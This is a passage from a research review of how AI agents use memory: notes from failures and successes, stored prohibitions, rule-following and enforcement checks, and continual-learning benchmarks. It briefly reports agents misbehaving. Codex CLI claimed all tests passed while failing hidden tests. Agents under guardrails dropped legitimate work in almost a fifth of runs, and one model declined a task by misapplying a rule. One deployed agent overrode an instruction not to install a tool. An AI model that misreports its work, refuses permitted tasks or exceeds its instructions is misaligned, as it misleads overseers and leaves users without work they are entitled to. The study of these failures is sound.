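Several studies have compared the two sources more directly by running the same agent with notes from failures only, successes only, or both, and with no notes. Allard and colleagues used GPT-5-mini on Gaia2, a benchmark that simulates a phone with 12 apps. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) used GPT-5.5 on requests that each need several online tools. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.5-27B on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave two models a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. The table shows its results for one of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2.

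| Study | Measure | No notes | Failures only | Successes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allard and colleagues | Tasks completed | 48.3% | 58.9% | 49.9% | 56.1% |
| *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* | Answers correct | 68.1% | 71.0% | 72.2% | 73.2% |
| Yin and colleagues | Tasks completed | 61.2% | 83.8% | 86.8% | 96.3% |
| Tan and colleagues, one-sentence principles | Combined score | 41.6 | 46.9 | 43.5 | 45.9 |
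| Tan and colleagues, summaries of attempts | Combined score | 41.6 | 43.8 | 47.8 | 46.2 |

Either kind of note was better than none in every row. Which kind was better varied from row to row, and in three of the five rows, one kind alone did better than both together.

#### Search and execution

Allard and colleagues had an agent attempt 244 tasks once each and write a note after every attempt. The agent then attempted 76 new tasks that used the same apps but different contacts, files and calendars. Before each new task, another model picked the 20 most relevant notes.

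The new tasks comprised 28 search tasks, which involve finding information, and 48 execution tasks, which involve carrying out a series of actions. Compared with the agent without notes, notes from failures raised the success rate on search tasks by 14.3 percentage points, to 67.9%, while notes from successes lowered it by 6 points. On execution tasks, notes from successes raised the rate by 9.0 points and notes from failures by 6.9. Allard and colleagues suggest that failure notes rule out poor search strategies, while success notes reinforce sequences of actions that work.

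The evidence for this explanation is stronger for search than for execution. The agent attempted each task three times, for a total of 144 execution runs and 84 search runs. In the execution runs, success notes produced only 3 more successes than failure notes, which could easily be chance. In the search runs, failure notes produced 17 more successes than success notes, a large gap, but one based on only 28 different tasks.

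With notes from both sources, the agent seems mainly to have become more reliable on tasks it could already solve some of the time. The share of tasks it solved in all three runs rose by 8.3 points on execution and 10.6 on search, while the share it solved at least once rose less.

In a variant of the experiment, the agent read its earlier notes while it was still collecting new ones, as an agent in real use would. It did better on the tasks it was learning from but worse on new ones, scoring 50.7% overall instead of 56.1%. Allard and colleagues think that an agent with guidance makes fewer and narrower mistakes, so its notes leave out the naive mistakes that agents tend to make on a new task. When the agent kept only notes from failures, it scored 54.3%.

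#### Coverage and efficiency

*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* keeps lessons from failure and lessons from success in separate lists, a design called dual-polarity memory. Its agent receives a casually worded request with several parts and must search for suitable tools, choose among them and call each with the right inputs. After every batch of 20 tasks, the model reviews each attempt and drafts up to two lessons of each kind. It then merges the drafts into the two lists, which hold at most ten lessons each. During the next batch, the agent reads whichever lists the experiment allows.

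One attempt can produce lessons from both success and failure, because the model judges individual tool calls as well as the whole task. A valid response from a tool counts as a success and an error message as a failure, and the model is never given the correct final answer. Four simulated users each had 200 tasks. The agent did each user's first 20 without notes, which left 720 scored attempts for each version of the memory.

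| Notes in view | Needed tools found | Needed calls made correctly | Share of relevant calls that were correct | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 66.0% | 50.5% | 6.1 |
| Failures only | 81.0% | 71.9% | 49.0% | 6.3 |
| Successes only | 78.7% | 70.5% | 56.2% | 5.4 |
| Both | 81.1% | 72.4% | 53.7% | 5.5 |

The agent found more of the tools it needed with failure notes than with success notes (p = 0.002), but it also wasted more calls and took more turns to finish (p < 0.001 for both). The three versions with notes did not differ significantly in how many final answers were correct.

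In one task that called for ten pieces of information, the agent without notes made a single general search and chose only 20% of the tools it needed. With failure notes, it made five narrower searches and 16 tool calls over ten turns, and chose 80% of the tools it needed. With success notes, it also made 16 calls and chose 80%, but in five turns. No version got the final answer entirely right.

The agent did more here with lessons from failure, whereas lessons that only restricted it should have made it do less. This was probably because the prompt asked for failure lessons in the form of "constructive conditional guidance". Some of the lessons even removed restrictions. When the method ran on another benchmark with DeepSeek-V3.2, one failure lesson was to stop rechecking file operations that the tool had already confirmed, and another was to try the login details a user had supplied before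 asking for more. In both cases, the agent had failed by being too cautious.

Some of the benefit carried over to unfamiliar subjects. In a smaller test with two of the users, the agent answered requests from one user with notes it had built up for the other, whose tasks covered almost entirely different subjects. It answered 75.0% of the requests correctly, compared with 72.0% without notes. When it could also revise those notes as it worked, the figure rose to 78.5%, about the same as with notes made for that user from the start. The agent used both lists together in these runs, so it is unclear which kind of lesson transfers better.

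#### Whether a note does what it should

Yin and colleagues check each note before the agent may keep it. They return the agent to the decision that prompted the note and compare the probabilities of its possible actions without the note (P) and with it (Q). Their measure of the change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

M = ½ D(P‖A) + ½ D(Q‖A),

where A is the average of P and Q, and D(P‖A) is the sum of P log<sub>2</sub>(P/A) over all the actions. M is 0 if the note changes nothing and 1 if P and Q have no actions in common.

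Most of the 2,785 notes tested hardly changed the agent's choice. Some of the others had the opposite of their intended effect. Some notes about a failed action made the agent more likely to repeat it, and some notes about a good action made the agent less likely to take it.

The agent keeps a success note only if the size of the change, M, is at least 0.05 and the note makes the good action more likely and leaves it as the first choice. It keeps a failure note only if M is at least 0.12 and the note either makes the failed action less likely or makes a different action the first choice. Checking the direction of the change, as well as its size, produced most of the improvement. On 402 new tasks, the agent completed 73.4% when it kept every note, 74.9% when it checked only size, and 96.3% when it checked both.

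The agent completed 12 more of the 402 tasks with success notes alone than with failure notes alone, but the failure notes had to pass a stricter test, which complicates the comparison. If the agent has two possible actions and is equally likely to choose either, a success note has to raise the good action's probability from 50% to about 75%, while a failure note has to cut the bad action's probability from 50% to about 13%. The agent also did about ten points better with checked failure notes alone than with unchecked notes of both kinds. On this benchmark, checking the notes mattered more than whether they came from success or failure.

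The check is crude. On ALFWorld, it uses only the first token of each action, usually the verb, so it can't distinguish putting a dirty plate in the sink from putting it in the cupboard.

Two other studies support keeping notes from both successes and failures. In *MAGE* (2026), the agent's accuracy on a set of math word problems fell from 88.2% to 80.4% when its success notes were removed, although results without them varied widely. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) found on two benchmarks that notes from failed runs helped more than notes from successful ones, and that both together helped most.

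#### The form of the note

Tan and colleagues varied the form of the notes as well as their source. Their agent used Wikipedia to answer questions, half of which were unanswerable, for example because they rested on a false premise. The score weights correct answers at 0.7 and appropriate responses to unanswerable questions, such as declining to answer, at 0.3. The agent took notes on 200 questions and then attempted 400 new ones.

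When the notes were summaries of whole attempts, the agent scored higher with summaries of successes than with summaries of failures (47.8 versus 43.8 with DeepSeek-V3.2, and 48.4 versus 39.5 with Qwen3-235B). When the notes were one-sentence principles, it scored higher with principles drawn from failures, by 3.4 points with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.8 with Qwen3-235B. A plausible reason is that the summary of a success gives the agent an example it can imitate, while the summary of a failure gives it a bad example that a one-sentence principle would leave out.

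On Qwen3-235B, however, the agent scored lower with principles from either source than the 42.0 it scored without notes. Comparing only the two sources can therefore mislead, because an agent may still do worse with the better kind of note than with no notes.

### Failure lessons that stay in view

In most of these experiments, the agent sees its notes throughout a task. In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the wrong way to use lessons from failure. A rule such as "broaden the search after several empty results" is useful only when searches return nothing. If the rule is always visible, the agent has to decide at every step whether it applies, and it often decides wrongly.

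Ji and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and ACE, an existing method that builds a playbook of advice and puts it in the agent's context. In one task on WebShop, a benchmark that simulates an online shop, the agent found a product that matched the request. But its context contained recovery rules from an earlier task, and it kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything. Such mistakes were common enough to affect the average scores. After the researchers removed the failure lessons from ACE's playbook, the agent's score on new shopping tasks rose from 0.335 to 0.391, where 1 is a perfect purchase. On Mind2Web Replay, which uses recorded visits to real websites, the average share of steps completed rose from 56.2% to 64.3%.

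Deleting the lessons also removes whatever help they gave, so Sentry keeps them but shows them only when the agent needs them. A monitor checks the agent's last five steps for signs of trouble, such as a loop or a claim that the agent's observations don't support. If it finds any, it shows the agent up to five lessons from similar failures. It then checks the next ten steps and stores a new lesson only if the agent has recovered. The monitor never has access to the task's score.

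To isolate timing, Ji and colleagues froze one playbook and used it in two ways on the same 50 new tasks from each benchmark.

| Version | WebShop score | Mind2Web Replay completion |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.186 | 42.1% |
| Monitor, no stored lessons | 0.251 | 53.3% |
| Monitor, lessons shown only after a failure | 0.364 | 65.1% |
| The same, with the whole playbook also always in view | 0.296 | 59.9% |

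Keeping the playbook in view removed more than half of the gain from the lessons on WebShop, and a little under half on Mind2Web Replay. The agent with the playbook in view still did better than with no stored lessons, but it also received the matching lessons whenever it got stuck. The playbook also gave the agent more to read, which may account for some of the drop.

The harm seems to extend beyond bare prohibitions. Many entries in Ji and colleagues' example playbook are instructions to act. One is to click the purchase button when the item meets the requirements, which the hesitating agent failed to do.

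Guidance that isn't a stored lesson can also do harm if it comes at the wrong moment. In another version, the monitor gave guidance at every scheduled check, whether or not it had detected a failure. The agent scored 0.136 on WebShop, compared with 0.170 when it worked alone on the same tasks. When the monitor gave guidance only when it saw signs of failure, the guidance usually did no harm. Ji and colleagues reran the agent from 200 points where the monitor had stepped in, once with the guidance and once without. The final score was higher with guidance in 74 cases, lower in 25 and the same in 101.

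### Why the results disagree

Timing is the most directly tested of the possible explanations, since Ji and colleagues kept the lessons the same and changed only when the agent could see them. But it can't be the whole explanation, because in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* the failure lessons were always in view and the agent still did better with them. Those lists held at most ten lessons, each with a note on when it applies, and the agent ran on GPT-5.5, a much stronger model than Qwen3.5-9B.

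Stronger models may be better at ignoring a lesson that doesn't apply, but nobody has tested this. Ji and colleagues repeated their main comparison with the larger GPT-OSS-120B, and Sentry still did best, but they did not repeat the test of keeping the playbook in view. Anthropic's study offers some indirect evidence that a model's strength affects how it uses notes. 机器之心 reports that Sonnet 4.6, an older model, read its notes before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so about nine times in ten without a reminder. When Anthropic instructed Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and then test its guesses about what had gone wrong, its score nearly doubled. The instruction that helped this weaker model was different from the one that hurt two stronger models, so a proper test would give the same instruction to both weaker and stronger models.

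Anthropic's result also shows that a strong model does not make up for a lack of notes from successes. This doesn't directly contradict Allard and colleagues' finding that GPT-5-mini did best with notes from failures, because Anthropic limited what the model could write, while Allard and colleagues limited which finished notes it could read. Those finished notes already contained procedures.

The type of task clearly matters in some cases. The best evidence comes from Allard and colleagues, who compared two types within one experiment and found an advantage for failure notes on search, though the number of tasks was small. The mix of answerable and unanswerable questions can also decide the result. Tan and colleagues averaged the results of four existing memory methods over two sets of questions. With DeepSeek-V3.2, memory raised the share of appropriate responses to unanswerable questions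 by 11.3 percentage points and lowered the share of correct answers to answerable questions by 2.1. With Qwen3-235B, the changes were 2.9 points up and 2.5 down. The agents had become more cautious without becoming better at finding answers. Such caution can raise the total score when some questions are unanswerable, but the same notes would look harmful if every question had an answer.

The remaining explanation is that a failure note helps when it includes what to do instead. This fits much of the evidence. The failure notes of Allard and colleagues and of *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* usually include an alternative, and they helped. It would also follow from the example of the eight approaches, where a list of failures narrows the choice but can't supply a solution. But no experiment here has isolated the effect of including an alternative. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* acknowledges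 that it did not separate the source of a lesson from the form of the guidance. Tan and colleagues varied the form, but they compared summaries with principles, and a principle from a failure could be either a warning or a recommendation.

Tablan and colleagues' experiment with banking agents comes closest to this comparison. After a failure, one agent could also record what to do instead, and it improved more. But the corrections that let it write these notes also gave it more information, so the agents differed in more than the kind of note they kept.

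A cleaner experiment would use one set of failures, with each lesson written as both a prohibition and an instruction of about the same length. For the failed email, the prohibition would be "never give the email tool a person's name" and the instruction "look up the address before using the email tool". If the agent did equally well with both on new tasks, the benefit would come mostly from the information about the tool, not the wording. If it did worse with the prohibition, the experimenter would still have to check whether it had obeyed the prohibition and then got stuck, or had ignored it.

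## Experiments on whether a stored prohibition stops the mistake

An agent can have a correct prohibition in memory and still make the mistake. For example, the stored note "never request more than 1,000 rows from the export service" can fail in four ways.

| The note is | What happens |
|---|---|
| Not retrieved | The harness doesn't load the note and the agent doesn't search for it |
| Not attended to | The note is in the context, but the agent acts as if it weren't |
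| Outweighed | The note has some effect, but the user's request for the whole table, or the model's habit of exporting everything at once, has more |
| Misapplied | The agent obeys the note where it doesn't belong, such as with another service that has no limit |

The chances of failure compound. If an agent retrieves the note 90% of the time, considers it in 90% of those cases, and follows it in 90% of the cases where it considers it, the note works 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Misapplication is a separate problem, in which the agent causes harm by following the note where it doesn't apply.

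Failed retrieval alone can explain many failures, and may explain those of Sonnet 4.6, which often answered without reading its notes. It is harder to tell whether an agent ignored a note or gave something else more weight, because the agent takes the same action in both cases, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell them apart. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, calls these cases "instruction omission" and "instruction override", but doesn't measure how often each occurs.

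### Naming the forbidden word

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, did this for about the simplest prohibition there is. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that each had one natural answer, such as "The capital of France is", and told it not to use that word. Rana also measured how likely the model was to give the word when nothing forbade it. This probability, P<sub>0</sub>, is the "semantic pressure" toward the word. The chance of a violation rose with it, roughly as

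p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P<sub>0</sub>), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>).

The model used the forbidden word in 5% of its answers when P<sub>0</sub>, the probability that it would use the word without the prohibition, was below 0.2, and in 44% when P<sub>0</sub> was 0.8 or more. The prohibition therefore reduced use of the word substantially when P<sub>0</sub> was high, from at least 80% of answers to 44%. When P<sub>0</sub> was low, it made almost no difference on average, because the model would rarely have used the word anyway.

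The prohibition raised the banned word's probability in 27% of the prompts where the model went on to break the rule, compared with 13% of those where it complied. Rana attributes this to priming: the word "Paris" in "do not use the word Paris" acts as a cue. But priming accounts for only a minority of the failures. In 40% of them, the prohibition lowered the word's probability noticeably but not enough, as if the model's habit outweighed it. In the other 33%, the probability changed little.

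Rana traced the opposing effects on the forbidden word to the last six of the model's 28 layers. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from the rest of the text, and a feed-forward component, which processes the result. In the final layer, attention lowered the forbidden word's score and the feed-forward component raised it. For high-pressure prompts, the feed-forward component raised the score by 12.4 units in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention lowered it by only 0.8 and 1.2. Rana then copied the model's internal state in a late layer from a run without the prohibition into a run with it. This raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 38 percentage points where the model had complied, and lowered it by up to 15 points where the model had failed. In those failures, the prohibition had on average moved the model's internal state closer to producing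 the word.

The model is small (7 billion parameters) and old (2024). Its task was to produce single words, whereas an agent's prohibitions mostly concern actions. Rana suggests forbidding a category ("do not mention any cities") instead of naming the word, but did not test this. The link with habit more plausibly carries over to stronger models, where studies of coding have found something similar.

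### Rules that go against habit

Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, gave several models programming tasks with six rules each, two of which went against what Tang expected a model to do by default. The models followed those two 90.5% of the time and the other rules 99.8% of the time, a difference of 9.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.8 to 11.8). Tang also wrote each rule in three ways, from terse tags to full sentences, and found no detectable difference in compliance.

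The violations behind this average were concentrated in two web-page tasks, which accounted for 36 of the 47. In these tasks, the models kept writing styles directly into the page despite a rule against it. They did so in 17 of 21 runs on one task and 19 of 21 on the other. Five of the 47 violations may have been caused by conflicting rules, since one rule required a separate style file and another required everything to be in a single file.

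In a follow-up with eight more prohibitions, a strong model never broke most of them, but it broke a ban on urllib, a standard Python package for working with web addresses, in all nine runs. It avoided urllib for the difficult job of connecting to the web by building its own connection, then used urllib for the minor job of splitting up an address.

A compliance rate of 99.8% also doesn't show that the rules changed what the model did, because a model gets credit for obeying a rule it would have followed anyway. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, tried to remove this credit. They ran tasks on nine models with the rule withheld, to see what the models did by default, and then separately scored the rules that opposed the default. They labeled some rules by judgment instead of running this test. They spread the rules over five places that a coding agent reads: the system prompt,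 which holds the developer's standing instructions; descriptions of tools; descriptions of skills, which are procedures the agent loads when needed; project files such as CLAUDE.md; and the user's requests. Twelve models current in mid-2026 each did 60 coding tasks three times. The table shows six of these models.

| Model | All rules followed | Rules against the default followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% |
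| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 69.8% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% |

All 12 did worse on rules against the default, by 3.6 to 7.4 points, and even the best broke more than a fifth of them. The exact levels are uncertain because a language model helped decide 87% of the verdicts, and when Huang and colleagues tried a different judge, it agreed with the original only 62% of the time. The gap itself looks reliable, since it was larger, about 13 points, among the verdicts that simple code could settle.

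The models broke 20.8% of the rules that forbade or capped something and 23.8% of those that required something, so prohibitions were no harder to follow than other rules. If naming a forbidden action often made these models more likely to take it, they should have broken prohibitions more often than requirements.

In a smaller experiment with nine older models, Huang and colleagues put conflicting rules in different places to see which ones the models would follow. The models followed rules in the system prompt, the project file and the user's request equally often, those in tool descriptions less often, and those in skill descriptions least often. The experiment used only four invented conflicts, and three models departed from this order. Still, it suggests that models may be more likely to follow the same prohibition in a rule file than in a skill. Such conflicts also arise in real use,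 where one deployed agent overrode an instruction not to install a tool.

### Obedience in the wrong place

An agent can also do worse because it follows a rule. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a one-page rule file and a series of small programs to extend. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without the file and 67.7% with it. The other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

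One line of the file told the agents to add idempotency keys, which let a server recognize a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. Another told them to do exactly what the task asked, which did not include adding these keys. Three agents followed the task, but Codex CLI added the keys. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported that the work was complete and all tests passed. The tests it had written itself had passed, but it had failed more than half of the hidden tests. With an unrelated file of the same length, it passed every hidden test, so the extra text did not cause the failures.

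These 11 steps came from four programs, and each agent did each program only once with the file, so it is unclear how often this would happen. The hidden tests also follow Dhuri's reading of the two lines. The line at fault was a demand, but an overly broad prohibition could do similar damage, much as out-of-place recovery rules did to Ji and colleagues' shopping agent.

*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty, 2026) describes a milder case at Microsoft. One rule required agents to close every object of a certain type after use. A later rule forbade them to close one such object, a web client that other parts of the program share. Engineers noticed the contradiction during a code review and narrowed the earlier rule.

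### Whether the mistake comes back

The Microsoft team added a rule each time a reviewer caught a mistake that seemed likely to happen again. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty then tracked nine kinds of mistake in later sessions. They counted 74 "session-exposures" and no recurrences.

Zero recurrences in 74 exposures is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an exposure is any session that took place after the team added the rule. Only 4 of the 11 sessions were mainly for writing code. Others were for reviewing code or investigating incidents, where an agent may have had no chance to make the mistake. Even if all 74 exposures had been real and independent opportunities, zero recurrences would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

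*DeepEdu-F* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite. Its agent, which ran on the small model Qwen3-4B, worked through 500 finance problems and adapted its notes as it went. It failed on 142, and 115 of these failures (81%) were related to at least one later failure. About half were related to five or more.

Two failures counted as related if their descriptions of what had gone wrong and why were similar enough by an automatic measure. There were so many failures that about 81% would have a later match even if only one pair in 27 were related and the related pairs were spread at random. But in that case only about a fifth would have five or more later matches, so some kinds of failure do seem to have kept recurring.

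The figure does not show whether the notes helped, because there was no run without memory. Without notes, the same model might have failed 142 times in the same pattern, which would mean the notes did nothing. If it would have failed 250 times, the notes prevented 108 failures, and the 81% describes only the failures that remained. Some evidence suggests that better notes would have helped. When Nguyen and colleagues let the agent revise, merge and delete its notes, and showed it earlier confirmed failures when it diagnosed a new one, its accuracy on new problems was 80.5%, compared with 70.0% for an agent that could only add notes.

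Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) ran the missing comparison on a small scale in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*. Three AI tools edited the author's personal records every day under a shared set of rules, and the author logged their failures for six weeks. The author then restored the records to their state just before each of five fixes and gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the original task, three times with the fix and three times without it.

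The agent finished four of the five tasks. In three of those, the mistake never happened, with or without the fix. Anyone who had watched the agent only after the fix would have credited the fix. Only one of the three tasks tested removing a written rule, which told agents to check the newest entry in a log before quoting a decision. The original mistakes involved other models, so a better model or a slightly different prompt could explain why they didn't return.

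Written rules did no better on an older model. Sonnet 4.5 badly overestimated how long a job would take in two of three runs without a rule about such estimates, and in two of three with one. Sonnet 5.5 declined that task because of another rule, which told agents to put off inessential work when a deadline was close. The restored records were out of date but the computer's clock was current, so old deadlines looked imminent.

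In the remaining case, the fix was a program that rejected any change with a wrong count of skills, and it clearly mattered. Without it, the agent added a new skill but left the number of skills wrong elsewhere in the documents in all three runs. With it, the agent got the numbers right in both runs that it finished.

### Rules that run as code

*ContextCov* turns a whole rule file into checks of this kind. A language model uses the headings above each rule to rewrite it so that it makes sense by itself. "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing", for example, becomes a rule about backend tests only. Another model then writes a program to enforce the rule. Some of these programs intercept commands before they run, and others inspect the code or the dependencies between its parts. If an agent tries a forbidden command, it gets an error message that quotes the rule and may suggest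 an alternative. Rules that need judgment go to a language model, which can only issue warnings.

Sharma tested this with GPT-5.2 on 300 real software problems from 12 projects.

| Version | Final code broke no rule | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Rule file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Rule file and criticism from another model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Rule file and automatic checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

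The compliance figures are biased toward the checks, because Sharma used the same checks to measure compliance and the agent had up to five rounds to satisfy them. The share of problems solved is better evidence, since it comes from the benchmark's own tests, and on that measure stricter enforcement made the agent slightly more competent. Extra attempts alone don't explain the gain, because the agent that received criticism also had up to five rounds and solved no more problems than the agent with only the file.

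A check doesn't depend on whether the agent retrieves a rule, attends to it or gives it enough weight. But it makes misapplication worse, because the agent can no longer ignore a rule that doesn't fit. In a human-reviewed sample of the violations that Sharma's checks found in existing code, about 17% were false alarms. The system is also designed to apply ambiguous rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three rival package managers everywhere, even if whoever wrote the rule meant only one folder. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's command filter once blocked a harmless edit to a document because the edit quoted a forbidden command. The filter would also have let the real command through if it had an extra option in the middle.

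### Prohibitions with conditions and alternatives

Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, deal with misapplication by writing more careful prohibitions. They condensed 461 records of coding agents' mistakes into 15 guardrails. Each states when it applies, what not to do, any exception and what to do instead. For example, if a test exposes a bug, the agent must not change the test to make it pass unless the task says the test is wrong. It should fix the bug and run the test again. The agent loads only the guardrails that match its current work. The guardrails are text and don't block any action, so the agent can still ignore them.

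Dai and Wang ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on each of 100 new tasks three times with the guardrails and three times without them. Every task contained a trap, such as an unsafe request or a command that didn't exist.

| Outcome | Without guardrails | With guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent did something it shouldn't have | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Agent handled the trap correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| Agent finished all the legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
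| Agent refused or dropped legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Full success | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The guardrails came from other tasks, so these prohibitions carried over, at least to new tasks with similar traps. The reviewers could tell which runs had guardrails, and this may have influenced their verdicts, but the drop in bad actions is large.

The agent became both more successful and more restricted. Full success required it to handle the trap, so much of the gain came from appropriate caution. It did not get better at the legitimate work (the fall from 49% to 42% could be chance), and in almost a fifth of runs it gave up work it could safely have done. This happened even though the guardrails included exceptions and alternatives. Dai and Wang didn't test guardrails without these, so their experiment can't show how much worse bare prohibitions would have been.

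### Has the agent learned, or has its environment changed?

A spelling checker reduces the misspellings in a writer's text but may not improve the writer's spelling. The program that rejected wrong skill counts seems to have worked the same way, changing the agent's environment but not what the agent did on its first attempt. The agent still got the counts wrong at first, then corrected them after the program rejected the change and listed the errors.

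The source of a check also matters. Sharma's system derived its checks from the projects' existing documents before the agent began work, not from the agent's experience. Dai and Wang's guardrails do come from experience, but from earlier runs that the researchers collected and processed. If an agent wrote a check after its own failure and kept it for later sessions, the check would be a stored program, like those in Voyager's library. It would then be odd to say that an agent with a written note had learned but this agent had not.

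One way to tell whether the agent's notes or a check prevents a mistake is to count how often the agent tries the forbidden action, including the attempts that the check blocks. If blocked attempts become rarer from one session to the next on comparable tasks, the notes are changing what the agent does, but if they stay as common as before, only the check is preventing the mistake. None of these studies reports that count over time.

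## Benchmarks that separate remembering from getting better

An agent that stops repeating a mistake has improved in one narrow way. Researchers test whether memory makes an agent better at its work more generally by giving it a long series of tasks and tracking its performance. The results are easy to misread because scores can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to memory.

### Why a rising score does not show learning

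Scores may rise over a series of tasks because the later tasks are easier. A strong model can also score well throughout without retaining anything. Lorica (2026) points out in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* that an agent may solve 95% of its tasks and still not be improving.

Flat or falling scores can mislead too. Lenton and colleagues ran several models without memory on Continual-ARC, their benchmark of grid puzzles. Every model did worse when a type of puzzle came back than when it first appeared. The models had nothing to forget, so the returning puzzles were probably harder. An agent that learned a little over the same series might have shown no improvement.

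A reset run, with the agent's memory wiped before each task, deals with both problems. Task difficulty affects the reset run and the ordinary run equally, so any difference between them, apart from chance, comes from what the agent kept in memory.

### A stream of recurring puzzles

Each puzzle in Continual-ARC has a rule that turns one colored grid into another, and the agent has to work out the rule from examples. One such rule arranges the original grid and three rotated copies of it in a square. The puzzles require no specialist knowledge, so an agent is less likely to improve just by drawing on facts from its training.

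The main stream has 200 puzzles, made from 25 rules that each appear eight times. A rule tends to appear a few times in quick succession and then disappear for a while, with the longest gap lasting 141 puzzles. The rule always returns with a new grid. Each puzzle starts a new conversation and carries a label that identifies its rule, so the agent doesn't have to recognize the rule to find the right note.

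The agent has a budget of 16 points per puzzle for feedback. It can submit a grid and find out only whether the grid is right, or it can ask for a demonstration, which is another grid with its correct answer. Each wrong answer or demonstration uses 1 point, with a limit of eight of each. An unsolved puzzle counts as using all 16 points. If the agent solves a puzzle after three demonstrations and one wrong answer, it has used 4 points, or 25% of the budget.

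Lenton and colleagues measure learning over the stream as

L = (U<sub>0</sub> − U) / (U<sub>0</sub> − U*),

where U is the average share of the budget that the agent spends and U<sub>0</sub> is the share it spends in the reset run. U* is what it would spend with perfect memory, paying the same as the reset run when a rule first appears and nothing after that. Suppose the reset run spends 50%, perfect memory would spend 10%, and the agent spends 30%. Memory could have saved at most 40 percentage points and actually saved 20, so L = 0.5. An agent that keeps nothing useful scores about 0, and one whose notes make it worse scores below 0.

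After the stream, the agent can't store anything more and takes two tests of 100 puzzles each. The seen test has four new grids for each of the 25 rules. The held-out test has 100 puzzles whose rules never appeared in the stream. On each test, the share saved is

S = (U<sub>0</sub> − U) / U<sub>0</sub>.

If the reset run spends 40% of the budget on a test and the agent spends 30%, S = 0.25. Because S is a ratio, it can make a small saving look large. A drop from 2% to 1% of the budget gives S = 0.5, although the agent saves only one percentage point.

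### What each kind of memory saved

Most of the experiments used two models, the small Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash. Lenton and colleagues compared five ways of keeping experience:

- **Notes as shipped.** The model runs in prime-agent, a publicly available harness, and decides for itself what to save.
- **Notes with expert guidance.** The same agent has instructions to write a program for each rule, check it against the demonstrations, save it and reuse it.
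- **Demonstration cache.** A simple system stores every demonstration the model has paid for and shows it again for free when the rule returns.
- **Program library.** The system asks the model for a program, stores it if it reproduces the demonstrations, and runs it first when the rule returns.
- **Trained weights.** Qwen learns to imitate GLM through updates to a LoRA adapter.

The table gives each result with its 95% interval.

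| Method | Model | L (stream) | S (seen test) | S (held-out test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes as shipped | Qwen | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | −0.01 (−0.04 to 0.03) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) |
| Notes as shipped | GLM | 0.12 (−0.16 to 0.36) | 0.12 (−0.03 to 0.27) | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.10) |
| Notes with guidance | Qwen | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.16) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.13) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) |
| Notes with guidance | GLM | 0.62 (0.49 to 0.75) | 0.74 (0.64 to 0.84) | 0.07 (−0.02 to 0.16) |
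| Demonstration cache | Qwen | 0.31 (0.19 to 0.45) | 0.37 (0.26 to 0.51) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) |
| Demonstration cache | GLM | 0.41 (0.29 to 0.53) | 0.44 (0.34 to 0.57) | −0.02 (−0.11 to 0.06) |
| Program library | Qwen | 0.43 (0.25 to 0.64) | 0.65 (0.46 to 0.86) | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.09) |
| Program library | GLM | 0.68 (0.49 to 0.87) | 0.81 (0.59 to 1.00) | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.14) |
| Trained weights | Qwen | 0.43 (0.33 to 0.54) | 0.57 (0.48 to 0.67) | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.35) |

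Once every rule had appeared, GLM with the program library solved 99% of the puzzles, and 92% of those solutions came at no cost. The demonstration cache stores only examples, not rules, yet it beat the notes either model kept on its own.

Almost none of this helped on unfamiliar rules, and only the trained weights made a clear difference. The cache and the library predictably helped little, since there is no reason to expect a program that solves one puzzle to solve another.

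Qwen's results with notes are weaker evidence about notes than they seem, because a model that has trouble operating its harness can't get much out of its memory. Qwen often failed to write its next move in a form that the benchmark could read, and about half to two thirds of its puzzles in the stream ended that way.

### Where the notes got lost

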